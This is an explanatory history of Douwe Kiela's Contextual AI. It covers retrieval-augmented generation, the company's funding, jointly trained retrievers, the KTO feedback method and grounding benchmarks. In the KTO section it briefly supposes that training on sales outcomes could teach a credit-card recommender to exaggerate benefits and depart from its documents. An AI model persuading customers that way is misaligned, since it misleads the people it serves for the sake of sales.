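# Douwe Kiela's founding and leadership of Contextual AI, 2023 to 2026

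## From retrieval-augmented generation to a new company, 2020 to June 2023

Contextual AI is a California company that sells businesses language-model systems that answer questions from the customer's own documents and cite them. Douwe Kiela and Amanpreet Singh founded it in 2023, and Kiela ran it until he joined Google DeepMind in 2026. Its products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a system fetches relevant passages from a document store and a language model answers from them. Kiela led the Facebook research team that introduced the method in 2020. While running the company, he publicly argued that specialized systems of this kind serve businesses better than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

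Kiela, who is Dutch and has a Cambridge doctorate in computer science, joined Facebook AI Research in 2016. He met Singh there through work on detecting hateful memes, according to *Bringing Context to Enterprise AI*, a 2023 account by their lead investor, Bain Capital Ventures. Both left in early 2022 for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where Kiela became head of research. Stanford's *Podcast episode* page from his Hugging Face period introduces him as a new adjunct professor in Symbolic Systems. One of his Facebook projects was the testing platform introduced in *Dynabench* (2021). Models were overtaking fixed tests within a few years, so the platform had people write new questions to challenge the best current models over several rounds.

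### How RAG works

A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that when a model has no other store, its knowledge is hard to revise or extend, nobody can see where an answer came from, and the model makes things up. They added a second memory of ordinary text. Kiela is the last of the paper's twelve authors, the senior author's position. Singh is not among them, although *From RAG to Richness*, a 2024 article by NVIDIA, an investor in the company, credits both founders with the paper.

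The team prepared the index once, by first cutting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called the document encoder then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where related texts are close together. These vectors make up the index.

When a question comes in, a second network, the query encoder, turns it into a vector of the same kind. The retriever (the component that finds passages likely to bear on a question) multiplies the question's vector with the passages' vectors and keeps the few that score highest, five or ten during training. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters named BART-large, then reads the question together with each of these passages in turn. The last step combines the results:

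p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

In this formula, x is the question, y is a possible answer, z is a retrieved passage, and Σ sums over the passages the retriever kept. p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives to passage z, which grows exponentially with the product of the two vectors. p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator produces answer y given x and z. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given x, z and the tokens before it. The formula uses ≈ because the sum leaves out the millions of passages that scored too low.

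Suppose the retriever keeps two passages with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the generator gives a certain name a probability of 0.9 after the first passage and 0.1 after the second. The name's total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second version of the model, RAG-Token, repeats this weighting at every token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

Training needs only questions and their right answers, without anyone marking which passage was useful. The probability of an answer depends on the weight the retriever gives each passage, so raising the probability of the right answer also raises the weight of passages that made it likelier. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the generator but left the document encoder unchanged, because each change would have meant rebuilding the index. However, the retriever they started from had already been trained with marked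 passages.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, RAG's answers exactly matched the reference answers 44.5% of the time. An earlier system that used the same kind of retriever but copied its answers from the retrieved passages scored 41.5%. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model without access to documents, scored 36.6% even with special extra training. RAG also led on two smaller sets, by 45.5% to 44.7% on WebQuestions and 52.2% to 50.6% on CuratedTrec. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. The copying system beat RAG on the standard test, 57.9% to 56.8%, while RAG beat T5 on another split, 68.0% to 60.5%. Most of these margins are small, and the results probably drew attention because of the model's small size.

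 BART-large has less than a twenty-seventh of T5's parameters.

The experiment that mattered most for a future business was a small one about world leaders. Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia, to compare with their 2018 index, and listed 82 leaders' posts that had changed hands between the two dates. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the documents therefore changed the model's answers without retraining. Even with the right documents, around three in ten answers were wrong, which is a lot for a question that Wikipedia answers directly.

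### Hallucination, grounding and attribution

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that the model's sources do not support. A statement can be false even when a source supports it, because a model may faithfully repeat a document's error. Grounding means restricting a model's answer to what the supplied documents support. Attribution means showing which source passage supports each statement.

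The 2020 model did not guarantee that its answers came from retrieved documents or that they could be traced to them. On Natural Questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since a system that copies from passages would score zero on those questions. It is an advantage in a quiz, but a bank might see it differently, because some of those answers presumably came from the model's parameters rather than from a document. Tracing text to a particular passage was also not always possible. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had most of the weight at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms*, but the weights then evened out, apparently because the generator could finish the title without help.

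*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), which Kiela also co-wrote, found that retrieval sharply reduced hallucination. It opens with an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, which had described the machine-learning professor Kyunghyun Cho as a former Go champion. In the main test, people judged 100 replies from each model in conversations on topics absent from the training data. BART-large alone hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies, compared with 9.6% for the version of RAG that uses one passage per reply and 7.9% for a variant that reads all the retrieved passages jointly. In one exchange, plain BART gave the footballer Thierry Henry's year of birth as 1931, while the retrieval models gave 1977.

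Giving the joint-reading variant 25 passages instead of five raised its hallucination rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. Retrieval also made replies less engaging. Judges found 71.2% of the one-passage RAG model's replies engaging, compared with 85.5% of plain BART's. The judges were researchers from the same lab and the sample was small, but neither is likely to explain a fall in hallucination from 68% to under 10%. A more serious limit is that the chats were about Wikipedia topics, which are very different from a company's contracts and technical manuals.

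### The seed round

RAG caught on, and by 2025, when *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* appeared, it had its own research literature. The commercial opportunity came with ChatGPT in late 2022. Kiela later told NVIDIA that he had seen "enormous frustration" among people who recognized the potential of language models but found them not quite ready, and that he knew the 2020 RAG design could be much better.

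Bain Capital Ventures met the founders early in 2023 and agreed within days to lead their first round of funding. Vu (2024), writing for the investment firm Greycroft in *Leading Contextual AI's Series A*, dates the seed financing to April 2023, while the company announced it on June 7. The round raised $20 million. Lightspeed, Greycroft and SV Angel joined, along with individual investors such as Elad Gil, Sarah Guo and Lip-Bu Tan. Bain's list of backers also includes Kyunghyun Cho, a professor.

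VentureBeat counted a team of 12 at Contextual AI, which fits Bain's "a dozen people", but SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI launches with $20M to build more reliable large language models* (2023) reported eight employees. They worked out of Bain's incubator in Palo Alto. The company's press release mentioned talks with several Fortune 500 companies about pilots, but it had no product for sale yet. "Now that we have our GPUs, we're training models," Kiela told Newcomer in *Former Facebook Research Scientists Raise $20 Million Seed Round* (2023), referring to the chips used for training.

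### The case for "artificial specialized intelligence"

The founders set out their argument in Contextual AI's *Announcing our $20m seed round*. Language models, they wrote, were impressive but not yet suitable for work, and they named six problems:

- data privacy, because companies had to send private data to someone else's servers
- customizability, because customers had almost no control over a model they reached only through an interface
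- hallucination
- compliance, because nobody had a clean way to remove or revise information inside a model
- staleness, with ChatGPT's knowledge ending in September 2021
- latency and cost

The press release issued the same day as the blog post lists only five problems. It omits staleness and the combined item on latency and cost, and it adds attribution, on the grounds that nobody can check or correct an answer without knowing its source. The blog post mentions the same problem under hallucination but doesn't name it. The lists probably differ only because different people wrote them, but attribution was the item closest to what the company would sell.

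The founders concluded from these problems that companies needed "artificial specialized intelligence", AI for one company's own problems, rather than artificial general intelligence. They asked why companies should pay for "a model that knows Shakespeare and quantum physics".

The founders planned to use RAG, which other developers were already doing in 2023 by connecting a vector database (a store that finds passages by the closeness of their vectors) to a model from OpenAI or another supplier. The founders thought these systems kept most of the faults they had listed. They were clearly right about privacy, because if the generator runs on a supplier's servers, each question sends the retrieved private passages to the supplier. SiliconANGLE reported that Contextual AI meant to let customers run its models on their own cloud infrastructure instead. Deleting a document from such a system's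 database also does not remove what the model learned in training.

The founders also argued that the usual way of assembling these systems limits quality because the parts aren't trained together. The retriever gets no signal about which passages helped, and the generator isn't trained on that retriever's output. Kiela told Newcomer that in existing models "the two separate halves of the brain don't really talk to each other". The founders wanted to build separate modules for memory, reasoning and language and optimize them jointly, a plan that became the company's main technical claim in 2024.

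The 2020 paper offers some evidence for this. When Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever and trained only the generator, the one-passage model's score on development data fell from 44.0% to 41.2% on Natural Questions and from 55.8% to 52.1% on TriviaQA, so joint training was worth three or four points. On a fact-checking task, however, an older kind of retriever that only matches words did slightly better than the trained one. In June 2023 the published case for integration was respectable but modest, and it came from models far smaller than the ones businesses were trying out.

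In the launch post, the founders also made a political argument, calling it "very dangerous" for language-model technology to be only "in the hands of a few incumbent big tech corporations" and saying there should be more players. They promised to use open-source software as much as they could and to contribute to it. The warning suited a startup competing with those corporations, though it may still have been sincere. Kiela has since moved to Google himself, which changes how the warning reads.

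### The BloombergGPT objection

The best evidence against specialization in 2023 came from finance. In March, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) presented *BloombergGPT*, a model with 50 billion parameters that the financial-data company Bloomberg had trained for its own field. The training text comprised 363 billion tokens of financial news, filings and web pages, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Their reasoning, which was close to the founders' slogan, was that a finance-specific model would serve Bloomberg better because most of its applications were in finance. The model did beat open general models of comparable size on financial tasks, by wide margins.

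GPT-4, OpenAI's new general model, was different. Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan first posted their comparison, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), in May, weeks before Contextual AI's launch. The revised version used the models as they stood in July. The scores are out of 100. The last row shows accuracy, and the others show F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

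| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in credit agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Questions about earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. It led by 35 points on the sentiment of financial news and by 33 on questions about earnings reports, the task most like what Contextual AI wanted to sell. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, which used different categories for the headline test, but such details don't explain a lead of 33 points. The right-hand column shows that small models trained for one narrow task still won easily on headlines and names. Specialization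 therefore worked for single tasks, even though the model specialized for a whole industry mostly lost to GPT-4.

The founders could have replied that Bloomberg was wrong to put its specialist knowledge into BloombergGPT's parameters, because this gave the model the faults that RAG was meant to fix. The model's financial documents end in July 2022. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposed a cheaper approach, estimated that the training run cost $2.67 million and noted that markets would soon make the model out of date. Specialization through retrieval keeps the knowledge in documents that the customer can change quickly. The earnings test gives this reply some support. Li and colleagues included the report's text and tables in each prompt, so GPT-4 could use them and did not have to rely on its parameters for a company's accounts.

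That reply defends only part of the launch argument. If a general model reads supplied documents better than a finance model does, the obvious choice for a customer is to buy GPT-4 and attach a retriever, the combination the founders had dismissed. Training on unrelated material such as Shakespeare may also have been useful, since Li and colleagues suspected that the size of OpenAI's models and the way they were trained explained their strength in numerical reasoning. Contextual AI would have to show that a retriever and a generator trained to work together could beat a much larger general model with good search, and by enough that a bank would pay for the difference.

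## Training retrieval and generation together, and the $80 million round, 2024

In March 2024, nine months after its launch, Contextual AI announced that it had built the kind of system its founders had promised. Its *Introducing RAG 2.0* described how to train the retriever and the language model together, and reported that the resulting models beat RAG systems built on GPT-4.

### "Frankenstein's monster"

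As in 2023, the company blamed the way businesses assembled RAG from separately trained parts. A developer typically took an embedding model (which turns text into vectors), a vector database and a language model that only its supplier could inspect or change, then connected them with prompts or software that passes text from one part to the next. Contextual AI called the result a "Frankenstein's monster" because each part worked but the whole worked badly.

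The parts of such a system are frozen, meaning that the developer runs models trained by someone else without changing their parameters. Aditya Bindal, the company's vice president of product, explained the term in a recorded talk, MLOps Community's *The Future of RAG* (2024). He said that customers could easily build a demo this way but then struggled to improve it, because further prompting helped less and less.

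Suppose a bank employee asks what it costs to pay off a fixed-rate mortgage early. The bank's files include a brochure about the costs of fixed-rate mortgages, which lists only application fees. They also include a contract clause under which borrowers who "redeem before term" owe 2% of the balance. The brochure's wording is closer to the question, so the retriever gives it a weight of 0.8 and the clause 0.2. The generator assigns the right answer a probability of 0.05 with the brochure and 0.9 with the clause. By the 2020 formula, the right answer's total probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. If the system gets it wrong, the developer can reword the prompt, but the frozen retriever will still give the brochure more weight the next time an employee asks.

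Joint training uses the right answer to correct the retriever. The clause contributed 0.18 of the right answer's 0.22 probability, or 82%, with only 20% of the weight. Training moves each passage's score in proportion to the gap between those two shares, so it raises the clause's score by 0.62 and lowers the brochure's by the same amount. After one full step, the clause has a weight of 0.46 and the right answer a probability of 0.44, twice what it was. Real training adjusts the network's parameters in much smaller steps over many questions, so the retriever can learn more general patterns, such as that "pay off early" and "redeem before term" mean the same thing. However, the sum covers only the passages the retriever kept, so training can't directly raise the clause's score if it ranks too low to be included.

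### RAG 2.0 and contextual language models

Contextual AI used the name RAG 2.0 for training the retriever and language model together at every stage. It ran backpropagation, the standard method of working backward from an error to find how each parameter contributed to it, through both parts. The company called these models contextual language models. According to Bindal, it first trained the parts together on general material, so that the model learned from the start to answer by searching. It then specialized the system for one customer's task.

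Specializing meant teaching a system how to answer, not having it memorize the customer's documents. Bindal gave the example of a system that recommends credit cards. New cards come out every year with new rates and perks, so the system should look these up. Training should teach it how a good recommendation reads and how much detail to give.

Bindal presented all this as a return to the 2020 paper. He said the paper's main contribution was showing that freezing the parts is a mistake. That reading is generous, because Lewis and colleagues froze only the retriever, and the benefit of training it varied. Training it raised RAG-Token's score from 37.1% to 46.5% on WebQuestions but only from 51.1% to 51.9% on CuratedTrec.

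Contextual AI also wanted to train the document encoder, which the 2020 team had left unchanged. When an audience member asked Bindal what would happen to the vectors already in the database, he replied that customers should monitor the whole system with a fixed set of test questions. This would reveal the problem, but the vectors would still need recomputing. He also said that the company sometimes trained the whole system and sometimes only parts of it, to save computing.

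By August 2024 the platform combined several retrievers with a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages so that the most useful reach the language model. NVIDIA wrote that the platform also worked with open models such as Mistral and Llama, depending on the customer's preference. Other companies had pretrained those models without Contextual AI's retriever, so joint training could start only at the fine-tuning stage. In Krietzberg's *Contextual AI*, an interview published that September in the newsletter The Deep View, Kiela said that RAG 2.0 made the two halves of the brain "literally grow up together", but the retriever and language model were probably trained together less thoroughly than this suggests.

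### The comparison with GPT-4

Contextual AI compared its models with frozen RAG systems built on GPT-4 and on open models such as Mixtral. It used eight tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Factual questions that people typed into Google |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need facts from more than one article, here with a single search |
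| HaluEvalQA | Whether the model keeps to the evidence or hallucinates |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception |
| FreshQA | Facts that change quickly, with an index of web pages |
| FinanceBench | Questions about companies' finances, as a stand-in for customers' confidential data |
| Biographies (adapted) | Finding facts about people in 2,000 to 2 million tokens of text |

The company published its scores as charts, and its text said only that its models beat the strong baselines "by a large margin" and that the gains on customers' own data were even larger. The baselines were credible, since the stronger one used worked examples in the prompt, carefully divided documents and hand-tuned prompts. Still, SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its 'RAG 2.0' platform* (2024) rightly described the comparison as an internal test.

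Contextual AI reported no GPT-4 results on HaluEvalQA and TruthfulQA, the two tests of hallucination, because it could not get the raw scores that GPT-4 gives to possible next tokens, which both tests require. The results therefore don't show whether the company's models hallucinated less than GPT-4, the comparison that would have mattered most to a bank. On the biographies test, the company ran GPT-4 Turbo only up to 32,000 tokens, although it accepted 128,000.

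The scoring on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA may also have favored a trained system. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference, so a model that has learned to give short answers in the expected form gains points even if its answers are not correct more often. The worked examples in the competing systems' prompts would have reduced this advantage but perhaps not removed it.

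A larger gap is that the company compared joint training with no training. A customer could also train the retriever and the generator separately, but the announcement includes no system trained that way. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues at the bank Capital One later ran this comparison on a small scale in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). They tested four combinations of a small retriever with a generator of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The joint method is RAG-Token, and the scores are average percentages of exact matches. PopQA is another set of factual questions.

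| What they trained | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 40.6 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5 | 41.6 |

Training improved results greatly, but it hardly mattered whether the retriever and generator were trained together or separately. On HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from training the generator, while the retriever found the right passages no more often than before, so some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. Joint training improved retrieval by two or three points more than separate training, but it took 49 hours on HotpotQA compared with 27.

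Lawton and colleagues found that joint training has one clear advantage, which is that it needs only questions and answers, while separate training needs someone to mark the right passage for each question. Few companies are likely to have such labels. The study used simple systems without a reranker and did not pretrain the parts together, so its results don't establish what RAG 2.0 achieved. They suggest that Contextual AI was right about frozen parts but may have credited joint training with gains that ordinary training would have brought.

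The GPT-4 and Mixtral of early 2024 are now several generations old, and the results do not show how the same approach would perform against the general models of 2026.

### Learning from good-or-bad judgments

A system also has to learn what a customer's users consider a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler one from Stanford, both need pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgment of which is better. Users seldom provide such pairs. When someone clicks thumbs-down, Bindal explained, an annotator has to write the answer that would have earned a thumbs-up. This is expensive for specialist subjects. Ethayarajh, in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, gave the example of two answers about the state of the Italian economy, which only a professional could rank.

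Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Kiela was the senior author. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an answer y to a question x, the method first computes how much likelier the answer has become since training began:

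r = log [p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)]

Training then reduces a quantity called the loss. In simplified form, giving good and bad answers equal importance, it is:

- for a good answer, 1 − σ(β(r − z))
- for a bad answer, 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly it flattens. The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from where it started. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, a good answer with r = 0 has a loss of 0.5, and raising r to 10 cuts the loss to 0.27. If the model raises r through a crude change that also lifts z to 10, the loss goes back to 0.5, so the model makes progress only by learning what made that answer good.

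Because the curve is flat at both ends, an answer with r very far from z hardly affects training. This reduces the effect of careless clicks, since mislabeled answers often have r far from z. Ethayarajh and colleagues noted that it can also keep the model from learning examples that are correct but hard to learn.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. One model, trained on the same data with each method, solved 53.5% of a set of school math problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO, but its scores on general knowledge and programming differed by less than a point. Companies often have far more complaints than praise, so the more useful result for them may be that a 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO after the team threw away 90% of the good examples.

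They also have other records that can serve as feedback. Ethayarajh suggested marking customer interactions as "sale made" or "no sale made". These labels are easy to collect but crude. Bindal agreed that a person may not buy for many reasons, and said customers could experiment with which action to count. A worse problem, which neither of them raised, is that using sales as feedback rewards persuasion. A credit-card recommender that exaggerates a card's benefits may well sell more cards, and KTO would then train it to depart from its documents, when Contextual AI was selling systems that stick to them.

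Bindal also said that a thumbs-down would improve the whole system, including the retriever and even the part that extracts text from documents. The KTO experiments don't support this claim because they trained only language models, without a retriever. But KTO caught on as a general method. Jung, Han and colleagues developed another way to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

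Contextual AI's next method, anchored preference optimization, returned to training on ranked pairs of answers. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) noted that the better answer in a pair may still be worse than what a strong model already writes. Their method therefore lets the trainer choose whether to make that answer more or less likely. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored up to 7.65 points higher on a hard general test after training with this method on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had lightly corrected the model's own answers.

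### The Series A and the first customers

On August 1, 2024, the company announced that it had raised $80 million in a Series A, the round that usually follows seed funding. Greycroft led the round, and Greycroft partner Marcie Vu joined the board. Bain Capital Ventures, Lightspeed, Recall Capital, Lip-Bu Tan and Sarah Guo's firm, Conviction, invested again. The new investors were Bezos Expeditions, which invests for Jeff Bezos, and the venture arms of Nvidia, HSBC and the data company Snowflake. The announcement did not include a valuation. The company had about 50 employees, and SiliconANGLE noted that its platform was not yet generally available.

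In the announcement, Contextual AI described its approach as "systems over models" and "specialization over AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Kiela told Krietzberg that AGI is basically a consumer product, because nobody knows in advance what a consumer will ask, whereas a business almost always knows what it wants from a system. This is a better argument than the 2023 line about Shakespeare because it explains why a narrower system might be enough. The case for systems was weaker. The company wrote that well-integrated systems easily beat "badly designed ones, even with amazing language models", which is surely true but doesn't address what happens when someone designs a good system around an amazing model.

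The announcement named two customers, Qualcomm and HSBC. Qualcomm, the chipmaker, had signed a multi-year contract for a system to help its customer engineers search tens of thousands of technical documents. Qualcomm's own prototypes had stalled at an accuracy too low for use, and Contextual AI said it had "substantially improved" on them, without giving figures. HSBC planned to use the platform for research insights and guidance on internal procedures. Vu wrote the same day that both companies were already using the platform, but Contextual AI described HSBC's use and Qualcomm's full deployment as still to come.

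Much of the praise that came with the round was from investors, which makes it somewhat less reliable. HSBC's head of emerging technology said the product "will create value in many industries", and HSBC's venture arm had just bought a stake. Snowflake, which was about to offer the product to its customers, credited RAG 2.0 with "unmatched accuracy" in the article announcing its investment. NVIDIA, which disclosed its stake, repeated Kiela's estimate of a roughly tenfold advantage, meaning that a model with 7 billion parameters could do the work of one with 70 billion. Vu wrote that accuracy was "up to 4x" the baseline but didn't say what the baseline was. None of them published a test that would let a reader check these numbers.

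Qualcomm's statement is stronger evidence than the investors' statements, because Qualcomm was not among the named investors and had tried to build a system itself before it signed. The investors may still believe what they say, and a bank that invests in a supplier has presumably looked at it closely.

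## The grounded language model and the case against general chatbots, 2025

Contextual AI made its platform generally available on January 15, 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI launches RAG 2.0 platform* (2025), the platform supplied the embedding model, retriever and language model together, so customers no longer had to combine parts from several suppliers. The company had developed the platform with early customers in fields such as finance and engineering.

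### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an engineer at a chipmaker asks for the maximum supply voltage of the K7 chip, revision C. The company's 2022 datasheet gives 3.6 volts in a table, a 2024 correction notice lowers this to 3.3 volts for revision C, and a brochure calls the chip "5-volt tolerant".

The platform parses these documents before anyone asks about them. Parsing turns a PDF into text that a model can search and read, and it has to preserve the reading order, section headings and tables. If the parser shifts a column in the datasheet, 3.6 may end up under "minimum", and no later step is likely to catch the mistake. In *Benchmarking Contextual RAG Agents*, Singh reported an average score of 87.0 on OmniDocBench, a test of parsing, 4.6% ahead of the next-best commercial product.

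When the question arrives, the system first plans how to search, Kiela told VentureBeat. It then uses a "mixture of retrievers", several search methods that suit different kinds of data. A keyword search finds passages containing the rare term "K7", while a vector search finds passages about "maximum operating voltage", even though the engineer used other words. Contextual AI's head of engineering, quoted by the search company Elastic, a later partner, said it was convenient to run both kinds of search in one database. If the answer is in a database table, the platform writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. On BIRD, a test of this skill, 73.5% of its queries gave the right result.

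The reranker then sorts the passages. In Singh's tests, the retrievers returned 100 passages and the reranker passed the best eight to the language model. On March 11, Contextual AI (2025) launched a version that takes instructions in plain English. The chipmaker could write, "Correction notices supersede datasheets. Disregard marketing material." This is useful because companies' documents often contradict each other, and similarity to the question does not show which document is in force.

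Contextual AI described limits to the instructions in *Introducing the world's first instruction-following reranker*. The reranker sorts by relevance first and instructions second, so a brochure that closely matches the engineer's wording could still rank high. It also lacks the current date, so a customer has to name a year rather than write "this year".

On BEIR, a collection of search tests, the reranker scored 61.2 and the runner-up, from Voyage AI, scored 58.3. Its ability to take instructions was unique only briefly. MongoDB's *rerank-2.5 and rerank-2.5-lite* (2025) announced instruction-following rerankers from Voyage AI that August. Contextual AI openly released its own second version the same year. *Open-Sourcing Reranker v2*, by Halal and Agrawal, listed three sizes, with 1, 2 and 6 billion parameters.

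Finally, the language model reads the eight passages and writes that the limit is 3.3 volts for revision C, citing the correction notice in the same sentence. If none of the passages is relevant, it should decline to answer.

The citation lets the engineer open the notice, see when the company issued it and check the 3.3-volt figure. But the model generates citations as it writes the answer, so it can cite a passage that doesn't support the sentence. Citations also don't show which passages the system missed. If the retrievers had missed the notice, the answer would have been 3.6 volts with an accurate citation to the datasheet, and checking that citation would probably have made the engineer more confident in the wrong number.

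Singh also tested the whole system on RAG-QA Arena, where a judge compares each answer with one written by a person. The score is the share of comparisons the system wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Contextual AI's system scored 71.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined with Cohere's search models scored 66.8%. Singh called this a 5.4% improvement, but the two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points.

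This comparison is a proper test of the founders' 2023 argument because the rival system was a strong general model with good search. Singh gave both systems the same instructions and the same number of passages. The lead looks genuine but small, and the supplier was testing its own product. Two weeks later, Kiela called the lead "a pretty substantial margin" in Cerebral Valley's *Build specialized RAG agents with Contextual AI* (2025).

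### The grounded language model and FACTS Grounding

In March 2025, the company began offering the platform's language model separately as the grounded language model (GLM). Contextual AI's *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* argued that better retrieval is not enough, because general models often hallucinate even when given the right document. They may rely on what they learned in training instead, or fail to follow an instruction to stick to the source.

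The GLM was itself a general model that Contextual AI had trained further. The base model was Meta's Llama 3 according to the launch post, Llama 3.3 according to Singh, and Llama 3.1 70B according to Google Cloud's customer page. Google Cloud also says Contextual AI first thought it might have to build a model from scratch. None of the three sources gives the original Llama's score on the tests where the GLM scored highest, so they don't show how much the extra training helped.

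The main evidence for the GLM was its score on FACTS Grounding, a test Google researchers had published three months earlier. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,719 examples, each with a document, a human-written request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, and they average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000.

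The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each response. They first check whether it addresses the request, since a model could otherwise avoid mistakes by saying almost nothing. A response fails this check only if all three reject it. Each judge then passes the response only if the document supports every factual claim in it. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

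VentureBeat reported 88% for the GLM and lower scores for three general models. However, the GLM's score came only from the 860 examples Google had made public, while the figures for Claude and GPT-4o also included 859 private ones. Averaging Jacovi and colleagues' results for the public examples gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Score reported at the launch | Score on the public examples |
|---|---|---|
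| GLM | 88 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 84.6 | 82.9 (experimental version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 78.8 | 78.2 |

The GLM still comes first, although its lead over Claude shrinks from about nine points to six. Google held back the private examples because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. There is no sign that Contextual AI did this, but a score on the public examples can't rule it out.

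The judges are also unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues compared their verdicts with people's on 402 responses. With the prompts the researchers chose for the test, the judges passed 32% to 56% of the responses that people had found ungrounded, and failed 5% to 17% of those people had found grounded. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the search company Vectara, likewise found that automated judges still struggle to spot hallucinations. A gap of two or three points on FACTS Grounding therefore means little. Models also tend to rate their own answers about 3% higher than others', but this can't have helped the GLM, since no judge was a Llama model.

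A high score shows only that a model's answers are faithful to the document it was given. A model that receives only the 2022 datasheet and answers "3.6 volts" passes, though the answer could ruin a revision C chip. The test also doesn't measure retrieval, because every example comes with the right document. Jacovi and colleagues removed PDFs that text-recognition software had made unreadable, and left out requests that needed expertise or complex reasoning. These choices were sensible for a test of grounding, but they excluded much of what Kiela said was hard about company data.

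General models soon caught up. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, an unofficial tracker, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, level with the GLM after three months. Google then replaced the judges with newer models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported these scores with the new judges and the same examples:

| General model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
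|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 36.2 |

These scores can't be compared with the GLM's 88%, because the change of judges lowered scores generally and Cheng and colleagues did not test the GLM. The scores still give Kiela's argument some support, since newer models were not reliably better grounded. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor despite coming first on the wider set of factual tests. Grounding seems to depend on what a developer trains for, but Google was able to train for it without giving up a general model.

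The table predates the general models that led in late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth in the November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That ranking is based on users' blind votes, which measure preference rather than grounding.

### Kiela's case in 2025

In his interviews that year, Kiela made three arguments, and they don't fit together perfectly.

Kiela told VentureBeat in March that a company in a regulated industry has "no tolerance whatsoever for hallucination", so the model that suits its marketing department is wrong for its sensitive work. He gave the example of a document that states a formula and adds "this is only true for most cases". Most models, he said, repeat the formula without that qualification, while the grounded language model (GLM) includes it. He also considered the ability to say "I don't know" a powerful feature, but admitted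 that such a model is "maybe a bit more boring".

The GLM did not meet the standard Kiela set, though many businesses would want such a model. It scored 88%, so about one response in eight failed, even though the documents were chosen to be readable and the requests to need no expertise. The GLM can also add conversational commentary that its sources don't fully support, although developers can switch this off.

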